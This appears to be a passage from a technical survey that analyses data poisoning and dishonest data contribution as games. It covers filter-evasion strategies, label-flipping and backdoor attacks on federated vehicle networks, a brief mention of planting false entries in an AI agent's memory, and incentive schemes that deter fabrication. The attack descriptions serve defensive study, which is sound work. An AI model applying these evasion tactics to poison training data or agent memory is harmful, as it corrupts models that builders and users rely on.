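Many filters measure how far each item lies from the centre of its class and remove everything beyond some radius. False items far from the centre tend to do the most harm, so an attacker who knows the radius places them just inside it. The filter then catches none of them, though it still limits the damage each one can do. It also keeps discarding genuine items that fall outside the radius.

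Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used this to argue that fixed choices cannot be an equilibrium. In their game, the curator chooses a radius while the attacker chooses where to put a given number of false items. The argument goes as follows:

1. Whatever radius the curator chooses, the attacker's best response is to put every false item at its edge.
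2. The curator then does better with a slightly smaller radius, which removes all the false items and hardly any more genuine ones.
3. The attacker moves to the new edge, the curator tightens again, and both move towards the centre.
4. Eventually the false items are so close to the centre that removing them would cost more in genuine data than it saves. The filter is now useless, so the curator opens it fully, and the attacker moves back out.

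The paper's abstract says that no pure equilibrium exists, but the proposition says only that one is "very unlikely". A pure equilibrium exists only for a dataset in which false items stop being harmful at exactly the radius where tightening the filter stops being worthwhile.

### Choosing the filter at random

The curator can escape this cycle by choosing its filter at random. In an invented example, false items placed just inside the threshold of a loose filter lower accuracy by 8 points, and those just inside the threshold of a strict filter lower it by 2. The strict filter lowers accuracy by another 3 points because it discards more genuine data. If the attacker knows which filter is in use, the curator loses 8 points with the loose filter and 5 with the strict one.

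Suppose the curator chooses at random, using the loose filter a quarter of the time and the strict filter otherwise. False items at the loose edge survive one time in four, so they do 2 points of damage on average. False items at the strict edge always survive and also do 2 points, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either place. The curator loses those 2 points plus an average of 2.25 in discarded data. The total of 4.25 is less than the curator would lose with either fixed filter, even if the attacker knows the probabilities.

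Ou and Samavi require the damage from a false item, multiplied by its chance of surviving, to be equal at every radius the curator uses. They tested the idea on Spambase, a public set of 4,601 emails, with a support vector machine as the spam filter and an attacker who controlled 20% of the training data.

| Share of data removed | Probability of each filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% or 15.7% | 51.2%, 48.8% | 85.6% |
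| 5.8%, 9.4% or 16.3% | about one third each | 86.1% |

They report that both mixtures beat every fixed filter they tried, and that using more than three radii made little difference. But the half-point gain from the third radius is smaller than the standard error of about 0.9 points for a test set of 1,381 emails.

The probabilities also look imprecise, possibly because Ou and Samavi estimated the damage from their experiments with fixed filters, a limitation they acknowledge. With two radii, the probabilities imply that a false email at the looser edge does about twice as much damage as one at the stricter edge. With three radii, they imply three times as much damage, although the strictest filter has barely changed.

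### Trimming over many rounds

A curator who collects data continuously can react to what arrived in the last round. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) models this as a repeated game. In each round the attacker submits mild or extreme false values, and the curator trims loosely or strictly.

The following payoffs are invented but fit their assumptions. Under loose trimming, the curator loses 3 and the attacker gains 2 if the attacker submits mild values, while the curator loses 11 and the attacker gains 10 if the values are extreme. Under strict trimming, the curator loses 8 in genuine data and the attacker gains nothing. In a single round, the only pure equilibrium is strict trimming against extreme values, though both sides would do better with loose trimming and mild values. Unlike Ou and Samavi's game, this one has a pure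 equilibrium because strict trimming removes even mild values, so the attacker can't gain by switching to them.

Repetition can support the truce. In the version that Fu and colleagues call tit-for-tat, the curator trims loosely until the data fall below a quality standard, then trims strictly for ever. Suppose cheating earns the attacker g per round and complying earns g − δ. Let p be the probability that a round of cheating goes unnoticed, and let d be the weight the attacker gives to the next round relative to this one. Complying is worth (g − δ)/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth g/(1 − d·p), so the attacker complies if

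δ < g·(d − d·p)/(1 − d·p)

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the truce holds if complying earns at least 18% of what cheating earns. If 90% of cheating goes unnoticed, the minimum rises to 53%.

If the data are noisy, the quality will eventually fall below the standard by chance and end the truce. Fu and colleagues propose an "elastic" rule, which tightens or loosens the filter in proportion to how extreme the last round's false values were. They analyse it with equations based on an axiom from physics rather than on the players' best responses. The equations predict that both sides' payoffs will oscillate indefinitely, but in the experiments the filter and the attacker settled within about ten rounds.

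They also trained a support vector machine on a dataset of 600 items, with an attack ratio of 0.4. Accuracy was 96.8% on clean data and 95.5% with false data and no filter. When the attacker placed the false values just inside a fixed filter, accuracy was 94.9%, worse than with no filter. Tit-for-tat reached 96.1%, and two versions of the elastic rule reached 95.6% and 95.7%.

The drop from 95.5% to 94.9% illustrates the danger of a predictable filter, although the 0.6-point difference is fewer than four items in a dataset of this size. The advantage of the adaptive rules is harder to interpret because the researchers programmed the attacker to behave differently against each filter. From another test, they conclude that an attacker gains by following the equilibrium strategy. But under the elastic rule, false values made up 14% of the remaining data when the attacker followed that strategy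 and 23% when the attacker always departed from it. The conclusion could still be right if the surviving false values did less harm in the second case, but the researchers did not measure harm in this test.

### The vehicle-message game

Sagduyu and colleagues' game about vehicle safety messages simplifies filtering to a yes-or-no decision, which makes the equilibrium easy to calculate. The network has no central server, so each vehicle averages its model with those of vehicles in range. The attacker alters a legitimate message by overwriting the features that matter most to the classifier with extreme values typical of falsified messages.

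The defence gives every message labelled "legitimate" a suspicion score. The score rises if the message:

- resembles falsified messages more than legitimate ones
- has values in the extreme range of falsified messages
- has many falsified messages among its 11 nearest neighbours
- fits the classifier's predictions badly
- has many near-identical copies

The defence relabels the most suspicious messages as falsified and can discard others. Every vehicle applies it once before sharing updates, so the vehicles together act as the curator.

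Let r_A be the attack's success rate without the defence and r_D its success rate with the defence. Attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by c_A, and defending reduces the curator's payoff by c_D. The table uses the example values r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.4 and c_D = 0.15.

| Curator | Attacker | Curator's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| defends | attacks | −r_D − c_D = −0.35 | r_D − c_A = −0.20 |
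| defends | stays out | −c_D = −0.15 | 0 |
| does not defend | attacks | −r_A = −0.80 | r_A − c_A = 0.40 |
| does not defend | stays out | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs leave out accuracy on ordinary messages because the defence hardly changed it. If a filter discarded useful data, c_D would have to include that loss.

The costs determine which of four outcomes occurs:

| Cost of attacking | Cost of defending | Equilibrium |
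|---|---|---|
| below r_D | below r_A − r_D | the attacker attacks and the curator defends |
| below r_A | above r_A − r_D | the attacker attacks and the curator does not defend |
| above r_A | any | neither acts |
| between r_D and r_A | below r_A − r_D | both randomise |

The example falls in the last region, where no fixed pair of choices is stable, as in the table game.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probability keeps the other side indifferent:

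1. Defending costs c_D and, if there is an attack, lowers its success rate by r_A − r_D. The curator is indifferent when the attack probability is c_D/(r_A − r_D) = 0.15/0.6, or 25%.
2. Attacking costs c_A. The attacker is indifferent when the average success rate is also c_A, which requires a defence probability of (r_A − c_A)/(r_A − r_D) = 0.4/0.6, or about 67%.

### Why dearer attacks weaken the defence

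The attack probability does not depend on the attack cost c_A. If c_A rises but stays within the mixed region, the attacker attacks just as often and the curator defends less often. Raising c_A from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves the attack probability at 25% and cuts the defence probability from 67% to 33%.

Each attack then succeeds 60% of the time instead of 40%, so the overall chance of a successful attack rises from 10% to 15%. The curator is no worse off, because the savings on defence exactly offset the extra damage. But other road users bear the damage without sharing the savings. The table game has the same perverse effect. In both games the effect ends once the cost is high enough, and here attacks stop when it exceeds 0.8.

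Lowering the defence cost c_D works better. Reducing it from 0.15 to 0.06 cuts the attack probability from 25% to 10% and leaves the defence probability at 67%.

In Sagduyu and colleagues' model, a better defence can make attacks rarer, but it cannot eliminate them while the curator is free not to use it. The no-attack region begins at c_A = r_A, where r_A is the success rate without the defence, so improving the defence cannot enlarge that region. Their conclusion that an effective defence shifts the game towards equilibria without attacks is therefore stronger than their conditions support.

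A curator who can commit to a defense in advance does better. In the example, publicly promising to defend every time deters the attacker and lowers the curator's expected loss from 0.20 in the mixed equilibrium to 0.15. Promising to defend slightly more than two-thirds of the time also deters the attacker and lowers the expected loss to about 0.10. But the attacker has to believe the promise, and the curator will be tempted to break it once the attacks stop.

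*MEMSAD* (2026) studies a related setting in which the attacker plants false entries in an AI agent's memory. The defender moves first by committing to a detector that rejects entries with anomaly scores above a threshold. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists if the defender must choose the threshold from a limited range.

### How many vehicles to compromise

In the experiments behind the vehicle-message game, attack success rose significantly with the number of compromised vehicles when there was no defence, but stayed low with the defence. The paper plots these rates but doesn't state them in the text. Demir and colleagues give figures for different attacks on the same kind of network, in which 94 vehicles had data. When the attacker flipped all the targeted labels on 25 well-connected vehicles, the classifier mistook 56% of malicious messages for benign ones. This rose to 70% with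 47 vehicles and 84% with 70. A backdoor attack succeeded barely 20% of the time with 10 compromised vehicles and about 90% of the time with 70.

In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), flipping all the labels on the 70 vehicles with the best local classifiers reduced overall accuracy to 53%, close to guessing.

The vehicle-message game treats the number of compromised vehicles as fixed, and its c_A is a single cost for the whole attack. A real attacker would also choose how many vehicles to compromise. In Demir and colleagues' label-flipping results, going from 25 vehicles to 47 adds about 0.65 percentage points of success per extra vehicle, and going from 47 to 70 adds about 0.58. If there were no defence and each vehicle cost the equivalent of 0.5 points to compromise, 70 would be the attacker's best choice of the three. At 0.7 points per vehicle, 25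 would be best.

An earlier game does let the attacker choose. In Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2023), *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, clients train a shared model to tell two types of radio signal apart, and each contributes 1,000 samples. The server's payoff is the model's accuracy minus a cost for each client it admits. The attacker's payoff is the negative of that accuracy, minus a cost for each client it poisons. These payoffs are the same as in the data game, with clients in place of items, so this game is also equivalent to a zero-sum game.

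The server can choose only how many clients to admit, because it cannot tell which ones are poisoned. If 3 of 10 clients are poisoned and the server admits 7 at random, it lets in 2.1 poisoned clients on average, whereas a server with a perfect detector would let in none.

Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi measured accuracy for different numbers of admitted and poisoned clients and calculated the equilibria from the results. With two clients, higher costs made the clients less willing to take part. This led to more frequent attacks, so the attacker's payoff did not fall. The server chooses how many clients to admit, but the amount of data per client is fixed, so the game still does not model how much data an honest contributor would collect.

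### When the attacker commits first

False data usually have to be in the training set before training begins. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, therefore model poisoning as a sequential game, also known as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first:

1. For any set of false items, the learner trains on the genuine and false data together and ends up with whatever parameters fit them best.
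2. The attacker predicts those parameters and chooses the false items that make them perform worst on separate, clean data.

This attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training procedure. The number of false items is fixed, at 3% of the training set in the main experiments. The false images keep their correct labels and, for neural networks, look much like genuine ones.

Lu and colleagues also reversed the order, so that the learner moved first and the attacker designed the false items in response. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on handwritten digits fell. The last column shows the attacker-first result after a filter called Sever removed the 3% of items with the most unusual influence on training.

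| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacker first | Learner first | Attacker first, with Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.13 |
| Simple neural network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Anticipating the learner's response made the attack more harmful in every case and more than doubled the damage to the convolutional network. Sever removed only 12% to 24% of the damage, and two other filters removed less. These attacks were not designed to evade Sever, so an attacker who also anticipated the filter's effect could probably do more damage.

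The attacker's knowledge also matters. False items designed for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's score by only 0.27 points, but items designed for the convolutional network harmed all three models.

Treating the game as zero-sum made the attack useless against neural networks, and the convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. In that version, the attacker maximises the same training loss that the learner minimises, including the loss on the false items. Items that are hard to fit raise this loss but don't necessarily make the model worse on clean data.

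*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes the same game, in which the attacker moves first. The learner can leave out any false items it detects, so attackers use only items that closely resemble genuine ones, much as Ou and Samavi's attacker stays inside the radius.

Lu and colleagues' method searches for a strong attack but cannot guarantee finding the strongest, so a more capable attacker might do more damage. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to the attacker-first problem for logistic regression, searching for the best solution overall instead of stopping at one that small changes cannot improve. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the learner repeatedly trains against the label flips that would most damage its current model. The paper proves that this process converges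 to a Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts close enough to one at which the most damaging set of flips is unique.

In the attacker-first experiments, which assign no cost to false items, Lu and colleagues found that the damage grew only modestly as they added more. They also tested two older attacks with false items held at 3% of the training set, and both did less harm when the training set was larger. An honest contributor who supplies more data may therefore weaken these older attacks even if the attacker adds false items in proportion.

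## Contributors who fabricate for gain, and payments for honesty

Rivals and people who fabricate for money may supply false data without wanting the model to fail. A curator has more influence over them than over saboteurs, because it can change what they gain from lying. It can penalise them, pay them, or control their access to everyone else's data.

### Rivals who pool their data

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study firms that train a model together but compete for the same customers. In their simplest game, N contributors each hold a sample of measurements and want to know the average of the whole population. Each is supposed to report the average of their own sample to a server, which averages the reports and sends back the result. Contributor i's payoff is:

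- reward = average squared error of the other contributors − λ·(contributor i's own squared error)

The weight λ measures how much contributor i cares about their own accuracy compared with their rivals' errors. A contributor with λ = 0 only wants to do harm.

A contributor can add random noise to their report. They know what they added, so they can subtract its effect from the server's result, and only their rivals suffer. The rivals can protect themselves by giving the server's result less weight and their own sample more.

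This game has no equilibrium with a finite amount of noise:

1. As long as anyone gives the server's result some weight, the other contributors gain by adding more noise.
2. As long as the noise is finite, the server's result contains some information, so ignoring it completely is never a best response.

An equilibrium does exist if the noise contributors can add is limited, for example because a wildly wrong report would be implausible. Every contributor then adds as much as the limit allows. Suppose there are ten contributors, and set the squared error of someone working alone to 1. Honest sharing would reduce it to 0.1. If the added noise has the same variance as an honest report, the equilibrium error is 0.18. If it has nine times that variance, the error is 0.53, and about half the benefit of sharing is lost.

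Contributors may also inflate their updates to pull a shared model towards their own data, as Chen and Wang (2026) describe in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*. Under their formula for estimating an average, if one of ten participants doubles every update, that participant's squared error eventually falls by about 17%, while the group's overall error rises.

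### A penalty for standing out

Dorner and colleagues propose penalising reports that differ from the average. Contributor i, who reports y_i, pays C·‖y_i − ȳ‖², where ȳ is the average of all reports and C is a constant that the server chooses. The server divides each contributor's penalty equally among the others, so it makes no profit, and honest contributors expect to receive as much as they pay.

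The minimum C follows from the effect of adding noise with variance α²:

1. The noise moves the average by only 1/N of its size, so it raises each rival's squared error by α²/N².
2. It moves contributor i's report away from the average by (N−1)/N of its size, so their expected penalty rises by C·(N−1)²·α²/N².
3. It also moves the average away from everyone else's reports. Each rival's penalty rises by C·α²/N², and contributor i gets that amount back when the server shares out the penalties.
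4. Adding noise is therefore a loss if C·((N−1)² − 1) is greater than 1, which means that C must exceed 1/((N−1)² − 1).

The threshold is 0.0125 with ten contributors and 1/3 with three. No penalty works with two, because both reports are always equally far from their average, so the payments cancel.

The threshold doesn't depend on λ, since contributors can remove their own noise from their own estimate. But λ affects whether they join, because joining honestly also helps their rivals. With ten contributors, joining is better than working alone when λ is above about 0.12.

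The penalty measures how unusual a report is, not how dishonest it is. A hospital with unusual patients could pay a large penalty for submitting honest data, or decline to take part and leave the model without data on such patients. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend keeping C low and using the scheme only with firms, not individuals.

Chen and Wang design payments for networks with no server. After each round, every pair of neighbours compares how abruptly their models have changed course, and the neighbour whose model changed more abruptly pays the other. If everyone else is honest, the total a participant can gain by manipulation stays finite however long training continues.

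### Noise instead of money

If contributors can't or won't pay each other, Dorner and colleagues propose that the server instead send a noisier result to anyone whose report stands out. They originally stated that this made honesty an equilibrium, but later found an error when they used a language model to try to formalise the paper's results in Lean, a proof checker. A contributor who ignores the server's result isn't hurt by noise in it, so they can add unlimited noise to their own report and ruin everyone else's estimates without making their own any worse.

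The corrected theorem limits how much weight contributors may give to their own sample. With ten contributors and λ = 1, the limit is about 31% when C is 0.025 and 92% when C is 1. But a large C also hurts honest contributors, because their reports never match the average exactly. Raising C from 0.025 to 1 increases an honest contributor's squared error from 12% to 55% of what it would be if they worked alone. The scheme can therefore restrain more aggressive rivals only by giving up much of the benefit of sharing. It can't deter a pure saboteur, who has no use for the server's result.

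### Penalties in simulated training

For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough penalties keep the noise below any chosen level. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss function and contributors who fix their noise levels in advance. Neural networks don't have such a loss function, so they also ran simulations.

The researchers used FeMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, and a set of tweets labelled by sentiment. Each writer or Twitter user was a client, and three randomly chosen clients sent updates at each step. A third of the clients added noise, at levels the researchers set. The researchers then calculated which level would have given those clients the highest reward.

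Without penalties, adding noise was profitable. With a large enough C, the most profitable noise level was close to zero. On FeMNIST, noise at level 9 raised the model's loss by 0.042, and a C of 0.00005 was enough to make this unprofitable. Even at four times that C, 90% of writers paid less than 0.006 on average when everyone was honest. Noise did more damage on the Twitter data, so the penalties had to be larger. At the highest C tested there, 90% of contributors paid less than 0.034 on average when everyone was honest.

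The clients' reward in these simulations was the final model's loss minus their net penalties, so they resembled malicious contributors more than rivals who also need a good model. If the server took the median of the updates instead of the average to limit the effect of noise, clients could do as much damage as before by adding more noise, but the penalties still deterred them.

### When access to data is the reward

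In Chen and colleagues' model of people who share measurements, contributors can fabricate data for free and are rewarded with everyone else's data. Giving the shared data only to people who submit enough of their own doesn't prevent fabrication, because someone can submit random numbers, receive genuine measurements in return and leave their own fakes out of their analysis. A more careful cheat would collect a few genuine measurements, fit a curve to them and generate the rest from it.

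Their solution makes the returned data worse for people whose submissions look different:

1. For each contributor, the curator draws a random sample of the others' data and returns it unchanged.
2. It compares the average of this sample with the average of the contributor's submission.
3. It adds noise to the rest of the others' data before returning them. The variance of the noise is proportional to the squared difference between the two averages.

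Fabricated measurements don't help because they contain no new information about the true average. Suppose there are 25 contributors, and each measurement has a variance of 1 and costs 0.0001 to collect. In the honest equilibrium, each contributor collects 20. A contributor who collects 5 and fabricates 15 more from them has a less accurate average, so the expected variance of the added noise is at least 2.5 times as large.

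A person working alone would collect 100 measurements and bear a burden (squared error plus collection cost) of 0.02. If everyone pooled their data, free riding would keep the total at 100 measurements, and the average burden would be about 0.0104. Under this scheme the group collects 500 measurements, and the average burden is at most 0.008, twice the 0.004 that full cooperation would achieve.

In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose a simpler contract for hospitals and research groups that may not be able to sell data. Each pair exchanges items one for one, up to the smaller of their two collections. If three groups collect 100, 60 and 20 items, the smallest receives 20 from each of the others. The curator asks each group about its costs and how much it benefits from data, then calculates how much each should collect. Honest answers are an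 equilibrium if the curator can enforce those amounts. If the curator can't, a group can understate its willingness to collect, so that others collect more, and then collect more itself to obtain their data.

The model doesn't include fake items, but the contract would encourage them if nobody checked. The smallest group could add 80 fakes to its 20 genuine items and receive 160 items instead of 40.

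### Comparing whole distributions

Fakes can have the right average and still be wrong in other ways. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare whole distributions, using an idea from the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures how far apart two samples are. For each contributor:

1. The curator picks one item at random from the others' data.
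2. It calculates what share of their remaining items are at or below that item.
3. It predicts this share from the contributor's submission, and the squared error of the prediction is the contributor's loss. A larger loss means a smaller reward.

For text and images, a neural network first converts each item into a list of numbers, and the curator repeats the steps for each position in the list.

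If the curator knows the prior probability of each possible distribution, it can make the best possible prediction from honest data. When the others are honest, a contributor then cannot improve the prediction on average by altering its data, so honesty is an exact equilibrium. Supplying more genuine data also lowers the expected loss.

Curators rarely have this knowledge, so a second version uses the share observed in the submission, to which the curator can add some of the others' data. Honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium, in which lying can reduce a contributor's expected loss by at most ¼·(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two datasets compared. This guarantee is weak because an honest contributor's expected loss is no larger than that amount and losses cannot be negative.

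The experiments are more encouraging. In one, 100 contributors each had 500 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset, and one of them added 500 fakes written by a language model. That contributor's loss rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. In another, a contributor with 1,000 flower photographs added 1,000 images generated by a diffusion model, and the loss rose from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Both generators were small, and a stronger one might produce fakes that are harder to detect.

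Simpler comparisons also detected these fakes. But in a simulation with yes-or-no data, Clinton and colleagues tried three standard tests, including a comparison of averages, and each rewarded at least one kind of fabrication, while their own method rewarded none.

### What no comparison can achieve

Under all these schemes, honesty is a contributor's best choice if everyone else is honest. A stronger goal is to make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) proves that no nontrivial scheme can achieve this in its setting. If nobody else collects data, a contributor can invent measurements from any normal distribution, and the curator has nothing to compare them with.

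The same problem limits the profit that a data market can make. Buying everything from the contributor with the lowest cost would be cheapest, but that contributor could then fabricate all of it, so the market has to buy at least one item from someone else. If the two lowest costs per item are c₁ and c₂, the market's profit in equilibrium is at least c₂ − c₁ lower than it would be if contributors never lied.

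The paper's scheme buys one measurement from the second-cheapest contributor and the rest from the cheapest, then adjusts the payments according to how much the two submissions differ. If the two contributors charge 1 cent and 3 cents per measurement, checking adds only 2 cents to the total cost, however many measurements the market buys. The scheme relies on both people measuring the same quantity and on the curator knowing their costs.

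### Checking against a hidden test set

A curator with some trustworthy data of its own can use it to test submissions directly. Contributors must not know what is in this test set, or they could tailor their data to it.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) values a dataset by how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to the hidden data. It divides the reward using the Shapley value, which is the average amount a contributor adds to the value of every possible group of the others. Submitting honest data maximises a contributor's expected reward if contributors agree on the statistical model and believe that the others are honest.

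Most of the experiments had three contributors, one of whom tried withholding, mislabelling and duplicating data, adding mislabelled synthetic items, and adding noise to the inputs. Honesty earned more than any of these until the researchers put too much noise into the test set. A cap on rewards also weakened the incentive to be honest. In one test, a contributor who submitted three copies of the same data reached the cap and earned as much as an honest one.

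Sim and colleagues also warn against using accuracy on the hidden set as the measure of value, because it can miss a backdoor.

If the curator has no test set, it can hold back part of each contributor's data and use it to test the other contributors' data. A contributor's reward must not depend on their own held-back data, or they could raise the reward by submitting data in which one part predicts the rest well.

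### Paying for updates that pass

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* uses a hidden test set to discourage poisoning. The server tests every client's update on 200 clean examples. If the loss is below 2.5, it pays the client 10 and includes the update in the model. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Training costs each client 2, so their expected payoff is:

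- 10·(probability that the update passes) − 2

An honest client whose update always passes has a payoff of 8, compared with −2 for a poisoner whose update never passes. Clients in this model value only payment minus cost, so even the "malicious" ones prefer to be honest.

The proof assumes that every update costs the same to produce. A client who only wants money could skip training and return the model the server just sent. That model would almost certainly pass, and the client would get 10 instead of 8. The threshold is also lenient. On a ten-class task, a model that gives every class the same probability has a standard cross-entropy loss of 2.30, so even guessing would earn the payment.

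When half of the 100 clients flipped labels, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 43.5% for ordinary averaging. The simulated attackers kept flipping labels whether or not they earned anything, so this result is evidence that the filter works but doesn't show whether payments deter attackers.

The reported spending is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the server consistently rejected poisoned updates. Fifty honest clients could have earned at most 20,000 over the 40 rounds, but the reported total is about 31,200. Either many poisoned updates passed or the total measures something else.

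### Penalties and payments in the share model

Penalties and payments change the cost of each item, so they enter the share model directly, where the clean share is c_m/(c_h+c_m). If the curator detects some false items after training, and the expected penalty for each false item is t, the fabrication cost rises from c_m to c_m + t. With c_h = 0.0005, c_m = 0.0001 and t = 0.0009, the clean share rises from 17% to 67%. The malicious contributor cuts back from 1,389 items to 222, and the honest contributor goes from 278 to 444.

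Here t is in units of accuracy, so for the attacker who valued a percentage point at $4, a t of 0.0009 is 36 cents per false item. If the curator catches one false item in ten, the penalty for each caught item has to be $3.60. The same penalty has only a tenth of the effect on an attacker who values damage ten times as much.

Payments can backfire. The next table starts from c_h = 0.0005 and c_m = 0.0003, and the honest payoff includes any payments and fees.

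| Scheme | Genuine items | False items | Clean share | Honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 469 | 781 | 38% | 0.14 |
| pay 0.0002 for every item | 625 | 1,875 | 25% | 0.06 |
| pay 0.0002 for items that pass a test | 832 | 892 | 48% | 0.23 |
| charge 0.0002 for every item | 347 | 486 | 42% | 0.17 |
| penalise false items by 0.0009 on average | 415 | 173 | 71% | 0.50 |

Paying for every item, genuine or fabricated, lowers both costs by the same amount. This is a larger proportion of the smaller cost, so the payment favors whoever has the lower cost. When fabrication is cheaper, the payment increases the fabricated share of the data. The honest contributor is paid for 625 items but still ends up worse off because the number of fabricated items rises so much. A payment of 0.0003 per item would cover the full cost of fabrication, and above that people with no interest in the model would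 start fabricating for profit.

Charging a fee for every item does the opposite, improving the mix and leaving the honest contributor better off even after paying the fee. But when fabrication costs more than collection, a fee makes the mix worse and a payment improves it.

The third scheme in the table assumes that all genuine items and 10% of false ones pass the test. In general, paying for items that pass improves the mix only if the pass rate of false items, divided by that of genuine items, is below their cost ratio, c_m/c_h. The limit in this example is 60%, which is easy to meet. But if a false item costs 1/130 as much as a genuine one, as the prices of machine-made and human data suggested, it must be less than 1/130 as likely to pass.

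In the sample-size model with c_h = 0.0001 and c_m = 0.000025, an expected penalty of 0.000075 per false item makes the two costs equal and ends the attack. If contributors are instead paid 0.00001 for every item, genuine or false, the number of genuine items rises from 200 to 258, but the number of false items rises from 300 to about 645, and the loss increases from 0.0125 to 0.0136.

### Clients who also value harm

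Suppose a client in the Bayesian mechanism also values the damage from an accepted poisoned update at H, in the same units as the payment. If poisoned updates pass with probability p, the client's payoff from poisoning is p·(10 + H) − 2. With p = 0.05, poisoning beats honest training, which earns 8, only if H exceeds 190. If the client refuses to help the model and would otherwise stay away, it attacks once H exceeds 30.

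The deterrent disappears if the attacker can make poisoned updates that always pass. Any positive H then makes poisoning better for the attacker than honesty, and the server pays for the poisoned updates. A fixed threshold of 2.5 makes passing easier late in training, because honest updates then have a much lower loss and the attacker can do considerable damage without exceeding the threshold.

Dorner and colleagues' penalty can deter a contributor who values harming rivals, but C has to grow in proportion to how much the contributor values that harm. With ten contributors, C must exceed 0.0125 in the basic model, but it must exceed 1.25 if one contributor values rivals' errors 100 times as much as that model assumes. Honest contributors still pay nothing on average, but the sums they win or lose by chance become 100 times as large.

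Chen and Wang exclude participants who want to disrupt training regardless of their own payoff. They note that such participants might even earn money under the scheme by consistently sending very small updates.

### When most of the data are false

Schemes that compare contributors with each other depend on most of the others being honest. Suppose a fraction f of the contributors in Dorner and colleagues' game shift their reports by the same amount b. The average moves by f·b, so the liars end up (1 − f)·b from it and the honest contributors f·b from it.

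When liars make up less than half of the contributors, they pay the honest ones. At exactly half, the extra penalties cancel, and above half, the honest contributors are further from the average and pay the liars. Dorner and colleagues warn that a large enough coalition reduces its own penalties in this way, and they do not claim that the scheme is proof against collusion.

A coordinated false majority can also make lying the best response for everyone else. Under a rule that rewards similarity, a contributor who expects the others to submit the same kind of fake data does best to imitate it. Coordination matters because independent random errors partly cancel in the average.

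A hidden test set avoids this problem because the curator compares each submission with clean data instead of with other submissions. The Bayesian mechanism's filter could in principle work with a malicious majority, although the experiments tested malicious shares only up to 50%. The curator must get the clean data from a source it trusts.

### One person with many identities

Someone with several accounts can form a coalition without recruiting anyone. The table applies Dorner and colleagues' penalty to ten accounts, some of which belong to one person who shifts every report from those accounts by the same amount b. It shows the effect on the honest contributors' squared error, the person's total net penalty, and how large C must be to deter that person.

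| Accounts controlled | Added error for each honest contributor | Total net penalty | C needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01·b² | 0.80·C·b² | above 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.04·b² | 1.07·C·b² | above 0.0375 |
| 3 | 0.09·b² | 0.93·C·b² | above 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.16·b² | 0.53·C·b² | above 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.25·b² | 0 | no C is enough |

The C needed to deter a person triples if they have a second account. If the server set C at 0.02, assuming that the ten accounts belonged to ten people, it would deter a person with one account but not a person with two.

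Paying per account creates a similar problem when contributors only want money. In the Bayesian mechanism, a client could train one honest update at a cost of 2, submit it from ten accounts and collect 100.

Sim and colleagues assume that nobody can raise their reward by posing as several sources. Without that assumption, the Shapley value can reward a contributor for submitting duplicates. Suppose two people hold equivalent datasets, and a model trained on either or both has a value of 1. Each person receives 1/2. If one of them registers the same data under a second name, and the extra copy doesn't change the model's value, each of the three accounts receives 1/3. The person with two accounts then gets 2/3, and the other person's reward falls to 1/3.

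In Chen and colleagues' data market, the curator checks data only by comparing the datasets of the two cheapest contributors. A person who controls both accounts can invent two datasets that agree with each other.
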